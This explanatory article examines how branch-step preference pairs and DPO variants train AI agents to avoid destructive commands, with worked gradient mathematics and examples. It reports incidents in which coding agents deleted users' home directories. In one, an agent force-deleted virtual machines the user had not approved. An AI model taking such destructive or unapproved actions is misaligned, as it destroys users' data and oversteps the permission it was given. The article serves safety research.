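# What Branching-Step Preference Pairs Teach AI Agents About Risky Actions

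## Agents, trajectories and preference pairs

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. At each step, it issues a command or calls a tool, then reads the result before choosing its next action. One way to train agents to avoid destructive actions uses pairs of recorded runs. The two runs in a pair are identical up to a certain step, where the agent takes a safe action in one and an unsafe action in the other. Training makes the safe action more probable relative to the unsafe one. Researchers have used pairs of this kind since 2024, first for mathematics and more recently for agents. It is unclear whether this training makes an agent sensitive to danger or only less likely to use the particular commands that appeared in the unsafe actions.

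### Agents and their records

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that plans towards goals, adapts over many uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The lack of oversight matters most here because an agent runs commands itself, so a person may not get the chance to read a bad command first, as they would if a chatbot had recommended it.

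A trajectory is the full record of one agent run, in order: the task, the model's reasoning, its actions and the tools' outputs. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes training agents to operate a desktop computer, and represents this history as an instruction followed by a repeating cycle of observation, thought and action. The model writes its reasoning before each action, so the action depends partly on that reasoning. The trajectory captures only a small part of the machine's state. For example, a file that the agent has never listed can be on the disk without appearing in the record.

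The example used from here on illustrates that gap. A user tells an agent that a disk is full and asks it to free some space. The agent measures the folder sizes and finds 400 gigabytes in a folder named `old_backup`, which nobody has touched for two years. Nothing in the trajectory shows whether another copy exists, so the folder may hold the only copy of someone's data. On the unsafe branch, the agent deletes the folder with `rm -rf`, the Unix command that removes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. On the safe branch, it first lists the contents or asks the user.

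Whether `rm -rf` is the right command depends on what the folder contains. If the folder had held temporary files that a program rebuilds on demand, running it would have been right, and asking the user first would have been a small nuisance. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding agent, that an instruction as plain as "clean the folder" can mask `rm -rf` and other operations that destroy data.

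Recent accidents illustrate this. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). In most of them, the agent had full access to the machine with no sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits damage. The model tried to redirect `HOME`, the variable that stores the location of the user's personal files, to a temporary directory, then mistakenly deleted the real home directory. The same command to delete whatever `HOME` points to does no harm if the redirection has worked, but wipes out the user's files if it has not.

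A case from August 2026 is even closer to the disk-space example. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to clear out the junk that agents leave in the temporary folder. During a safety test of the script, Claude deleted Guillemot's 700-gigabyte data folder, which included a week of work.

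Whether a command is acceptable can also depend on what the user has approved. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an internal OpenAI case in which a user approved deleting three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent could not find them, picked three others without asking, and force-deleted the workspaces. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the model goes beyond users' intent more often than GPT-5.5 in agentic coding tests, though at low absolute rates.

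A list of forbidden commands describes unsafe behaviour poorly, because an agent that never deleted anything would be useless for freeing disk space.

### Training on examples and on pairs

The simplest way to teach the safe branch is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. A developer collects trajectories in which the agent lists `old_backup` first, and adjusts the model so that listing becomes more probable at that point. The data never shows deletion as something to avoid, which can be a weakness. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that undesirable outputs can become more probable along with the desirable ones during SFT.

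A preference pair supplies the missing half. It consists of two outputs for the same input, one with the label "chosen" and the other with the label "rejected". Before 2023 the usual way to learn from such pairs was to train a second model to score outputs, and then to use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate scoring model and train on the pairs directly. For a single pair, the loss in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), meaning the number that training tries to make small, is

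$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $c$ the chosen output and $r$ the rejected one. The model in training assigns probability $\pi_\theta$ to an output, and the reference model assigns it $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the model after SFT. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training averages this loss over all the pairs.

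Each fraction measures how far training has moved the probability of an output from its starting point. The loss falls when the chosen output's fraction rises relative to the rejected output's. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. When β is large, a modest shift brings the loss close to zero and further training changes the model little, whereas a smaller β lets training keep moving the model away from the reference.

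Suppose the reference model gives listing the folder a probability of 20% and deleting it 60%, and training changes these to 40% and 15%. The probability of listing has doubled and that of deleting has fallen to a quarter of its original value, so the ratio of the chosen output's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of eight. The loss starts at 0.69, as it always does when the trained and reference models are identical, and falls to 0.59 if β is 0.1 or 0.30 if β is 0.5.

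All the information about safety is in the labels, because the formula has no term for danger. If somebody swapped the labels, the same procedure would train the agent to delete.

### Branch pairs and pairs of separate runs

A branch pair is a preference pair whose two outputs continue the same trajectory. The shared prefix is everything before the two separate, and the branching step is the first step at which their actions differ. In the disk-space example, the shared prefix contains the user's request, the command that measured the folders and its output. The chosen continuation lists `old_backup`, and the rejected one deletes it. The shared prefix takes the place of $x$ in the formula, and each continuation may be as short as one step.

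An alternative is to run the agent twice on the same task and pair the run that went well with the one that went badly. Such pairs are easy to collect because ordinary logs contain many of them, but two runs of one task tend to differ in many ways. The safe run might compress some log files, explain itself at length and ask about `old_backup` at step nine, while the unsafe run goes straight to the biggest folder and deletes it at step three. The labels cover all these differences, so the loss falls if the model becomes more likely to ask about the folder, but also if it becomes wordier or compresses logs more often. Over thousands of pairs, many of these incidental differences should cancel out, but those that correlate with safety will not. If careful runs also tend to leave the job half done, training will favour that too.

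With a branch pair, the shared steps cancel out of the comparison, which leaves the difference between the two continuations. That is a big improvement, but the continuations still differ in several ways at once. Listing and deleting have different consequences, and they also differ in the command's name, its length and probably the reasoning before it.

The method comes from work on math problems. In 2024 Lai and colleagues found that ordinary DPO did little for long solutions. They reasoned that a wrong solution often starts well and goes wrong partway through, so rejecting all of it also rejects the good steps. Their method, Step-DPO, keeps the correct opening as shared context and contrasts only the next step. To build the pairs, they collected the model's wrong answers and found the first faulty step in each, by hand or with GPT-4. They then had the model try again from just before that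 step, and kept a new step if it led to the right answer. Training on about 10,000 pairs raised the score of Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model, from 69.4% to 70.8% on MATH, a standard set of test problems. A supervised fine-tuned model of the same size rose from 61.7% to 64.7%.

One of their sample pairs comes from a problem about remainders on division by 12, where three shared steps arrive at the number −2505. The chosen step divides by 12 and correctly finds a remainder of 3. The rejected step adds a multiple of 12 to make the number positive, which is a valid method, but gets the sum wrong, giving −2505 + 2520 as 30 instead of 15. Training on this pair could make a model add more carefully, or it could just make the model less likely to add multiples of 12.

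The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how step-level pairs spread from mathematics to long agent tasks with many decisions. One system it covers, CausalFlow, alters individual steps to find the one that caused a failure, then pairs the faulty step with a corrected version. Branching is harder in practice with agents than with mathematical solutions, which are only text and can be resumed from any line. To see where a different agent action leads, a developer must first restore the machine the agent was using to its state at the end of the shared prefix.

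Xue and colleagues built their pairs at "critical forking points". They compared a failed run with a successful one from the same or an equivalent task, and looked for the first step where the actions differ although the two computers are in functionally equivalent states. They paired the failed run's reasoning and action at that step with a better version, either adapted from the successful run or generated with another model. They considered pairs of whole runs ill-suited to long tasks because the states no longer match. They also built pairs that start one step after the mistake and favor an output that stops to reflect over one that continues blindly. Their 32-billion-parameter agent completed 56.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, compared with 41.0% for the model they started from. That gain came from several stages of training, not the pairs alone.

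All of this work aimed to make agents more competent. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to safety in *SafeBranch*, where they trained simulated household robots on branch pairs of safe and unsafe actions.

### Recognising risk or avoiding commands

If the training works, the agent now lists `old_backup` before touching it. Two different changes in the model would produce that behaviour. One is risk recognition, where the agent's behaviour changes with the danger of the situation and carries over to new actions with the same harmful effect. The other is command avoidance, where the agent becomes less likely to use particular commands or tool names, whether or not the situation is dangerous. Both look the same in the situation the agent trained on, so telling them apart requires changing the situation or the tools.

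| Case | In the disk-space example | Risk recognition predicts | Command avoidance predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same command, harmless situation | The trajectory shows that the folder holds only cache files, which a program rebuilds on demand | The agent deletes the folder with `rm -rf` | The agent still lists, asks or refuses |
| Renamed tool | The folder may hold the only copy, and the deletion tool now has the name `reclaim_path` | The agent lists or asks first | The agent deletes the folder with the renamed tool |
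| New command, same harmful effect | The folder may hold the only copy, and the agent can empty it by synchronising it with an empty folder | The agent lists or asks first | The agent runs the synchronisation |

No single case is enough to show what an agent has learned. An agent that had become timid about everything would handle the renamed tool and the new command well and fail only on the harmless folder. An agent that had learned nothing would still correctly delete the harmless folder. Handling the new command safely also requires knowing what it does. An agent that has never encountered the synchronisation command may destroy the data, however cautious it is about deletion in general.

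Real agents may well fall somewhere in between, staying cautious when the target has a different name but not when the deletion uses a different method. So when an agent trained on branch pairs stops before deleting `old_backup`, it may be responding to the possible loss of the data or to the command `rm -rf`.

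## Why the shared steps drop out of the DPO gradient

If a developer gives DPO two complete trajectories as the chosen and rejected outputs, the loss formula covers every step of both, including the steps they share. The shared steps have equal terms in both outputs, and these cancel when the formula subtracts one output's terms from the other's, so the model learns only from the steps after the split. In several popular variants of DPO, the shared terms don't fully cancel, and developers sometimes don't notice.

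### From the loss to the gradient

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability that depends on all the text before it. The probability of a whole output is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum. For the chosen output $c$,

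$$\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid x, c_{<t})$$

where $c_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $c_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Now write $m$ for the whole quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, including the factor β, so that the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives the gradient in two steps. The slope of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is that slope times the gradient of $m$. The reference model is frozen, so its terms contribute nothing, which leaves

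$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid x, c_{<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})\right]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the first sum raises the chosen tokens' probabilities and the second lowers the rejected tokens' probabilities. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is the same for every token in both outputs, whether the token is `rm` or a closing bracket. It starts at β/2, because $m$ is zero while the trained and reference models are identical, and it shrinks as the model comes to favour the chosen output. In the earlier example, where the ratio of listing to deleting grew eightfold, the factor falls from 0.25 to 0.13 if β is 0.5, but only from 0.05 to 0.045 if β is 0.1.

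### The cancellation

Let $x$ contain only the user's request to free some space, and let the two outputs be the full trajectories. Both begin with the agent measuring the folders. At each position in this stretch, the two outputs have the same token after the same text, so the model assigns it the same log-probability in both, with the same gradient. The two gradients have opposite signs in the DPO gradient, so they cancel. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove this in *TAB-PO* for every position before the first token at which the two outputs differ.

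The shared terms cancel exactly for any parameter values, so the cancellation holds throughout training. They cancel in the loss as well as in its gradient, so this result doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm.

The shared steps cancel only because DPO subtracts one branch's terms from the other's. In supervised fine-tuning, all the terms have the same sign, so the shared steps add up instead. *Tree Training* (2025), which concerns efficient training on branching agent runs, gives the weights for this case. With two branches, a token in the shared prefix counts twice as much as a token that appears in only one branch.

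The shared steps that cancel can make up most of the data. *psRL* (2026) measured the overlap in agent training batches where each trajectory had been cut into segments that all start at the trajectory's beginning. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, about 95% of prefix tokens matched those in other samples. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figure was about 90%.

With plain DPO, a developer can move the shared steps into the prompt, as Step-DPO does, and get the same loss and the same update. Roitman (2026) explains in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that DPO sums log-probabilities over the response only, so prompt tokens supply context but have no terms of their own. Roitman's statement that all tokens in the chosen and rejected responses get a gradient is true of each response taken alone, but the gradients cancel where the two responses open with the same tokens.

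A branch pair therefore gives no direct feedback on anything the agent did before the split. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this point about mathematics, where pairs that split at a late step contain no information on whether the model chose a good strategy at the start. If an agent searched for large folders when it could have emptied a cache, a pair that splits at `old_backup` will not correct that choice. Fodeh and colleagues add that DPO does not raise the model's confidence in a correct token in the shared part, even if that confidence was low.

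The choice of branching step therefore matters. Lee and colleagues check safety rules before each action of their simulated robot and again when the episode ends. If a hazard shows up only at the end, a model that reads images and text reviews the episode and picks the step to return to. If it picks a step that is too late, the real mistake is in the shared prefix, and the loss has no term for it.

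### Tokens after the branching step

Agents often issue tool calls in JSON, a text format that uses braces, quotation marks and named fields. The safe call might be `{"command": "ls -la old_backup"}` and the unsafe one `{"command": "rm -rf old_backup"}`. The gradients for everything up to the opening quotation mark of the command cancel. Both calls also end with `old_backup` and the same closing punctuation, but these tokens follow `ls -la` in one call and `rm -rf` in the other. The model can give them different probabilities in the two contexts, so their gradients generally don't fully cancel. Fodeh and colleagues point out that even identical punctuation and field names need not cancel after the outputs diverge.

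Two tokens count as shared here only if all the text before them is also the same. *GAW-PO* (2026) describes an earlier method that treats a token in the rejected response as shared if it appears anywhere in the chosen response, regardless of context. In one arithmetic example, the method counts a wrong operand, 2, as shared because the chosen response has a 2 somewhere else.

More terms remain in the gradient if the pair continues past the branching step. On the safe branch, the agent might list the folder, find family photographs, ask the user about them and write a summary. On the unsafe branch, it might delete the folder and report success. All of this text enters the two sums with the same factor as `ls` and `rm`. Unless the developer masks the tool outputs (leaves them out of the loss), training also teaches the model to predict the list of photographs. If 300 tokens follow a 20-token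 action, the action makes up about 6% of its branch. DPO concentrates on the first action that differs only if the pair ends there or the developer masks everything after it.

It is less clear how much harm the extra tokens do. Fodeh and colleagues extracted structured records from patients' messages and scientific texts, where the tokens that decide whether a record is correct make up about 20% and 13% of the output. They call the share of the update that goes to the other tokens "gradient dilution", and they found that a visible share of the standard DPO update goes to formatting. They have not tested agents, but they suggest tool calls as a next step, since two nearly identical calls can differ in one decisive argument.

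Counting tokens probably exaggerates the problem. If the model already gives a token a probability close to 1, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw scores is close to zero. A closing brace that the model predicts with 99.9% confidence therefore has almost no influence on the update. *ConfPO* (2025) measured the size of each token's gradient in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on a small sample of sentences, and found that a few tokens have far larger gradients than the rest. When Fodeh and colleagues added extra weight for the decisive tokens to their main method, accuracy scores rose by only 0.1 to 1.5 points out of 100.

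Some evidence also suggests that DPO concentrates on early tokens anyway. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared a DPO-trained model with its reference on ordinary responses and found that their predictions differed most at the first few tokens and progressively less after that. But those responses were single answers, whereas the later steps of an agent's run contain new reasoning and commands. These are much harder to predict than closing braces, so dilution could be worse there. Ending the pair at the branching action avoids the problem with little downside.

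### Dividing by length

An output's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, and each term is zero or negative, so longer outputs tend to have lower log-probabilities. Some variants of DPO correct for this by dividing each output's log-probability by its length. The best-known is SimPO, which also doesn't use a reference model.

Division by length breaks the cancellation. A prefix token now has a weight of one over the chosen output's length in the first sum, and one over the rejected output's length in the second. If the lengths differ, so do the weights. Take a prefix of 400 tokens, with a chosen ending of 20 tokens and a rejected ending of 100, so that the full outputs have 420 and 500 tokens. Leaving aside the factor common to all tokens, the weights are:

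| Part of the pair | Tokens | Weight per token | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | 400 | 1/420 − 1/500 ≈ 0.00038 | 0.152 |
| Chosen action | 20 | 1/420 ≈ 0.00238 | 0.048 |
| Rejected action | 100 | −1/500 = −0.00200 | −0.200 |

Each prefix token keeps 16% of the weight of a token in the chosen action, but there are so many prefix tokens that together they outweigh the chosen action by about three to one. Each token's actual effect on the gradient also depends on how predictable it is. Still, a good part of the training signal meant to teach the agent to list before deleting now goes to text that both branches share.

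The direction of this push depends only on which output is longer. Here the chosen output is shorter, so training makes the shared steps more probable. If the chosen ending had 100 tokens and the rejected one 20, the prefix weight would be −0.00038 and training would make the same steps less probable. Safety pairs may well have longer chosen endings, because a careful question to the user takes more words than `rm -rf`. The agent would then become less likely to measure the folders, only because the chosen ending was longer.

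Putting the shared steps in the prompt solves this, because the lengths are then 20 and 100 and the prefix adds no terms to the loss. So the two layouts are interchangeable for plain DPO but give different results when the loss divides by length. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly masks the shared prefix in reinforcement learning and counts only the tokens after the reset toward length.

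Length normalisation is easy to switch on by accident. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) mention in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that the widely used training library TRL averages over tokens in its version of IPO, a relative of DPO, although the original IPO formula does not. Fodeh and colleagues offer length normalisation as an option for their own method, but their proof that the shared opening cancels does not carry over to that version when the two lengths differ.

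### Adding a supervised term

Many developers add a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid x, c_{<t})$$

λ sets the strength of the extra term, which is added because DPO alone can lower the probability of the chosen output. The term sums over only the chosen trajectory, so there is no rejected copy of the prefix to subtract, and it trains every prefix token directly.

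The supervised term can put about as much weight on imitating the shared steps as DPO puts on preferring the safe action. Suppose β is 0.1, λ is 1, and the supervised term averages over the 420 tokens of the chosen output, as is common. At the start of training, DPO gives each of the 20 tokens in the chosen action a weight of 0.05, for a total of 1. The supervised term gives the 400 prefix tokens a total weight of 0.95.

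Fodeh and colleagues' method mainly adds a supervised term that acts only on chosen tokens whose probability has fallen below a threshold, 87% in their standard setting. The term includes the shared opening in order to correct tokens that DPO would leave uncertain. Imitating sensible opening steps might improve an agent's general competence.

With a supervised term in the loss, an experiment no longer isolates the effect of the contrast between the two branches. If the trained agent turns out safer, the improvement may come from imitating careful runs, which requires no rejected actions. Restricting the supervised term to the tokens after the branching step stops it from training the agent to imitate the shared prefix, but it still trains the agent to imitate the safe action.

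### Safe-Align's weight on shared actions

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, tried to reduce the influence of shared steps with an explicit weight. Their method, Safe-Align, trains language models that plan household tasks for a simulated robot. Each plan is a list of short actions, such as finding some food and then grabbing it. The team made 1,809 pairs by having a language model rewrite safe plans from an existing dataset into unsafe ones.

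They observed that the first actions of a plan are usually fine and that unsafe actions come up later. If the first $k$ actions of the two plans are identical, Safe-Align multiplies their log-probabilities by a constant μ between 0 and 1. The score of a plan $y$ with $|y|$ actions is

$$s(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\left[\mu \sum_{i \le k} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_{<i}) + \sum_{i > k} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_{<i})\right]$$

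where $a_i$ is the $i$-th action. Training pushes the safe plan's score above the unsafe plan's by a set margin. With μ equal to 1, this is SimPO.

The sum over the first $k$ actions is the same for both plans. Call it $S$. Its contribution to the difference between the two scores is

$$\beta\,\mu\,S\left(\frac{1}{|c|} - \frac{1}{|r|}\right)$$

If the two plans have the same number of actions, the shared actions' terms cancel for every value of μ. If the lengths differ, dividing by length leaves a remainder, and μ only scales that remainder down. A developer who puts the shared actions in the prompt does not need μ.

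Huang and colleagues set μ to 0.75, which keeps three quarters of the leftover. In one of their examples, the unsafe plan is to cook a meal and leave the stove on. If the unsafe plan has ten actions, and the safe plan has the same ten followed by switching off the stove, the final action has a weight of 1/11, or 0.091, again leaving out the common factor. Each shared action has a weight of 0.75 × (1/11 − 1/10), or about −0.007, which comes to −0.068 for all ten. The loss therefore lowers the probability of the cooking steps, even though they are correct in both plans, and their total weight is three quarters the size of the weight on switching off the stove.

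The paper also derives a version of Safe-Align based on ordinary DPO, which does not divide by length. The printed equation mixes up the labels of the safe and unsafe plans in places, but once these are corrected, the weighted terms are μ times the same sum on both sides, so they cancel. The formula is therefore standard DPO for every value of μ, though Huang and colleagues remark on this only for μ = 1. The same cancellation applies to other schemes of this sort, such as *TD-DPO* (2026), which trains models for conversations in autism therapy and gives separate weights to shared and differing tokens. In a plain sum, a weight on shared tokens can have an effect only after the first difference.

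Huang and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and concluded that the contribution of identical actions "should not be disregarded entirely". On their own benchmark of 2,027 hazardous household tasks, 86.4% of plans were safe with Safe-Align, compared with 84.0% with SimPO.

The results do not show that the shared actions carry information about safety. According to the formula, μ affects training only through pairs of unequal length, where it raises or lowers the probability of the shared actions depending on which plan is longer. All the results come from single training runs, so some of the variation may be chance. The training settings also include a supervised weight of 1.0, which does not appear in the printed loss. If the supervised term covers the whole safe plan, as is usual, it trains the shared actions directly regardless of μ.

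### How the prefix still shapes the update

Even when every prefix term cancels, the prefix influences what the model learns, because the model has to read it in order to choose the next action. Let $p$ be the prompt and shared prefix together, $a$ the first differing token on the safe branch and $b$ the first differing token on the unsafe branch. In the example, these are `ls` and `rm`. The model's layers turn $p$ into a list of numbers, the vector $h(p)$, which represents what the model has taken from the text so far. The last layer holds a vector $u$ for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's raw score is the product of its own vector with $h(p)$. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the scores and divides by their total. The total is the same for `ls` and `rm`, so it disappears from the difference:

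$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid p) - \log \pi_\theta(b \mid p) = (u_a - u_b) \cdot h(p)$$

Training can increase this quantity by changing the vectors for `ls` and `rm`, which are the same in every context, or by changing $h(p)$, and with it how the earlier layers process the prefix. The gradient with respect to $h(p)$ is $u_a - u_b$, which is not zero because the two tokens have different vectors. This gradient passes back through all the layers that process the user's request, the folder sizes and the dates, so those layers are updated even though the prefix tokens have no terms in the loss.

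Engineers have to allow for this when they try to save computing time. An agent that is only generating text can process a prefix once and reuse the stored results for several continuations. The *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025), on a model for agentic coding, warns that simply reusing stored results in training would give wrong gradients, because it would leave out what the later tokens contribute through the prefix. *HARTS* (2026) presents a training system that avoids this error by adding up the gradients from all branches and then backpropagating the total through the shared prefix once.

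Theoretical work often leaves this part out. In one of their models, Yuan and colleagues hold $h(p)$ fixed and train only the last layer, so training cannot change how the network represents a situation. In another, each position in the text has its own parameters, and they show that one step of DPO leaves the probabilities before the first difference unchanged, to a first approximation. A real network uses the same parameters at every position, so an update that makes `rm` less likely at the branching step can also shift the probabilities of the earlier steps, even though the loss has no terms for them.

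In the disk-space example, the prefix records that nobody has touched the folder for two years, and it contains no sign of a second copy. The update could make $h(p)$ more sensitive to these facts, so that the model favours `ls` when data may be irreplaceable. But the loss doesn't require the agent to learn to recognise danger from the prefix. The loss on this pair would fall just as far if $h(p)$ shifted the same way after every request to free disk space, or if the vector for `rm` changed so that the command became less likely almost everywhere.

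## Where the probability taken from the unsafe action goes

An agent's probabilities for its next action add up to 1, so if training makes `rm -rf` less likely, at least one other action must become more likely. DPO does not specify which. In the disk-space example, some of that probability can go to another command that deletes the same folder. In several experiments, even the chosen output lost probability.

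### One update with four actions

Suppose the agent has measured the folders and will now do one of four things. It can run delete command A, `rm -rf old_backup`, or delete command B, `find old_backup -delete`, which removes the same files. It can also list the folder's contents or ask the user. The model starts with probabilities of 0.60 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.10 for listing and 0.05 for asking. The developer trains it on a branch pair in which asking is chosen and A is rejected.

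For now, treat each action as a single unit with its own raw score, or logit, written $z$. A softmax turns logits into probabilities by the division described earlier, and the total again drops out of the comparison that DPO makes:

$$\log \pi(\text{ask}) - \log \pi(A) = z_{\text{ask}} - z_A$$

The logits of B and of listing do not appear here, so the update does not change them. It raises the logit of asking and lowers that of A by the same amount. If that amount is 1, then before dividing by the total, asking goes from 0.05 to 0.136 and A from 0.60 to 0.221, while B stays at 0.25 and listing at 0.10. These add up to 0.707, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.31 for A, 0.35 for B, 0.14 for listing and 0.19 for asking.

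The total probability of deletion has fallen from 0.85 to 0.67, but the probability of B has risen, and B is now the most likely action. An agent that always takes its most likely action would delete the folder with A before the update and with B after it.

The probabilities of B and listing grew by the same factor because only the total they are divided by changed. For a small shift of size δ, the log-probability of every action outside the pair changes by δ(π(A) − π(ask)), so these actions become more likely while A is likelier than asking, and less likely after that. B's probability peaks at about 0.36. Once the logits have shifted by 3 in each direction, it has fallen to 0.18 and the probability of asking has risen to 0.73. More training would therefore help in this simple model, but the updates shrink as it continues. With β at 0.5, the gradient after a shift of 3 is about a tenth of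 its original size.

### The same loss with different outcomes

A real language model has no separate dial for each action. All the logits come from the same parameters, so an update aimed at asking and A also moves B. In the notation used earlier, the logit of a token is its vector $u$ multiplied by $h(p)$, the model's representation of everything before the branching step. If training moves $h(p)$ in the direction $u_{\text{ask}} - u_A$, the logit of B changes in proportion to

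$$u_B \cdot (u_{\text{ask}} - u_A)$$

If B's vector resembles A's, this is negative and B falls along with A. If B's vector resembles the vector for asking, B rises. It's hard to guess which will happen. Both `rm` and `find` can start a command that deletes files, but `find` also starts many harmless searches.

The loss depends only on the gap between the logits of asking and A. Each change in the table below widens that gap by 2, so they all produce the same loss. The logits of B and listing stay fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

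| Change in the logits | A | B | List | Ask | Total deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Ask +1, A −1 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Ask +2, A unchanged | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Ask unchanged, A −2 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Ask −2, A −4 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

When both logits fall, the agent almost never chooses A, but it is also less likely to ask than before training, and it deletes the folder with B about two thirds of the time. A developer could not detect this problem from the loss alone.

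### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named a fall in the chosen output's probability while the loss improves "likelihood displacement". Others had attributed such falls to competition between training examples or between the tokens of a long answer. To rule out these causes, the team trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. After supervised fine-tuning on the chosen words, they ran DPO on one random prompt and repeated this ten times for each pair of words.

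The chosen word still lost probability, by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its lowest point. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Some of the drops were harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

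Razin and colleagues then used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the chosen refusals to answers that complied. The model dates from 2024 and was answering questions rather than running commands, but the result shows that this kind of safety training can make a model less safe even when every label is correct.

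They traced the effect to similarity between the two outputs inside the model. For one-word answers, the token vectors matter: the chosen word's logit can fall if its vector points in much the same direction as the rejected word's. For longer answers, the team computed a score from the vectors $h$. Let $H_c$ be the sum of these vectors over all positions in the chosen output, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected output. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

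$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

Pairs with higher scores have more similar outputs, and their chosen output has a stronger tendency to lose probability. When the team removed the high-scoring pairs from the refusal data, the refusal rate no longer collapsed.

This is awkward for branch pairs, which are attractive mainly because their two sides are so alike. A developer could contrast `rm -rf` with `rm -ri`, which prompts for confirmation before removing each file. The pair would isolate the safety difference clearly, but the two outputs would probably have similar internal vectors. Contrasting `rm -rf` with a question to the user should reduce that risk, but it would introduce more incidental differences in wording and length.

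### Gradient entanglement and long prefixes

Yuan and colleagues reached a related result by asking what one DPO step does to each output separately. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta \log \pi(c) \approx C\left(\lVert g_c \rVert^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(r) \approx C\left(g_c \cdot g_r - \lVert g_r \rVert^2\right)$$

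where $C$ is a positive number that includes the step size. The gap between the two always widens or stays the same. But each change depends on the other output's gradient, which is why they call the effect gradient entanglement. If $g_c \cdot g_r$ is larger than $\lVert g_c \rVert^2$, the chosen output loses probability. If it is larger than $\lVert g_r \rVert^2$, the rejected output gains. They usually found the larger gradient on the rejected side, so both outputs tended to fall. In one run on a summarisation dataset, however, both rose. For safety training, that would mean an unsafe output becoming more likely in absolute terms.

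They also worked out the case of two outputs that differ only in their last token, which is close to a branch pair with a very short action. They used their simplified model with $h(p)$ fixed, and assumed that it initially spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens. At the last token, DPO then does what one would hope: the chosen token gains and the rejected one loses. The log-probabilities of the complete outputs change by

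$$\Delta \log \pi(c) \approx C\left(X + \lVert h(p) \rVert^2\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(r) \approx C\left(X - \lVert h(p) \rVert^2\right)$$

The term $X$ is the update's side effect on the shared prefix, which the model processes with the same parameters. $X$ sums one entry per prefix token, whereas $\lVert h(p) \rVert^2$ comes from the last token alone. With a prefix of several hundred tokens, $X$ is more likely to be the larger of the two, in which case both log-probabilities move in the same direction. But $X$ may still be smaller, because its entries can have different signs and partly cancel.

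$X$ describes the steps before the branching step. At the branching step itself, the safe action has still become more likely relative to the unsafe one, despite the joint fall. Developers who track the log-probability of whole trajectories could therefore see the safe run becoming less likely and wrongly conclude that the agent has become less cautious. The probability of the safe action given the prefix is a better figure to record.

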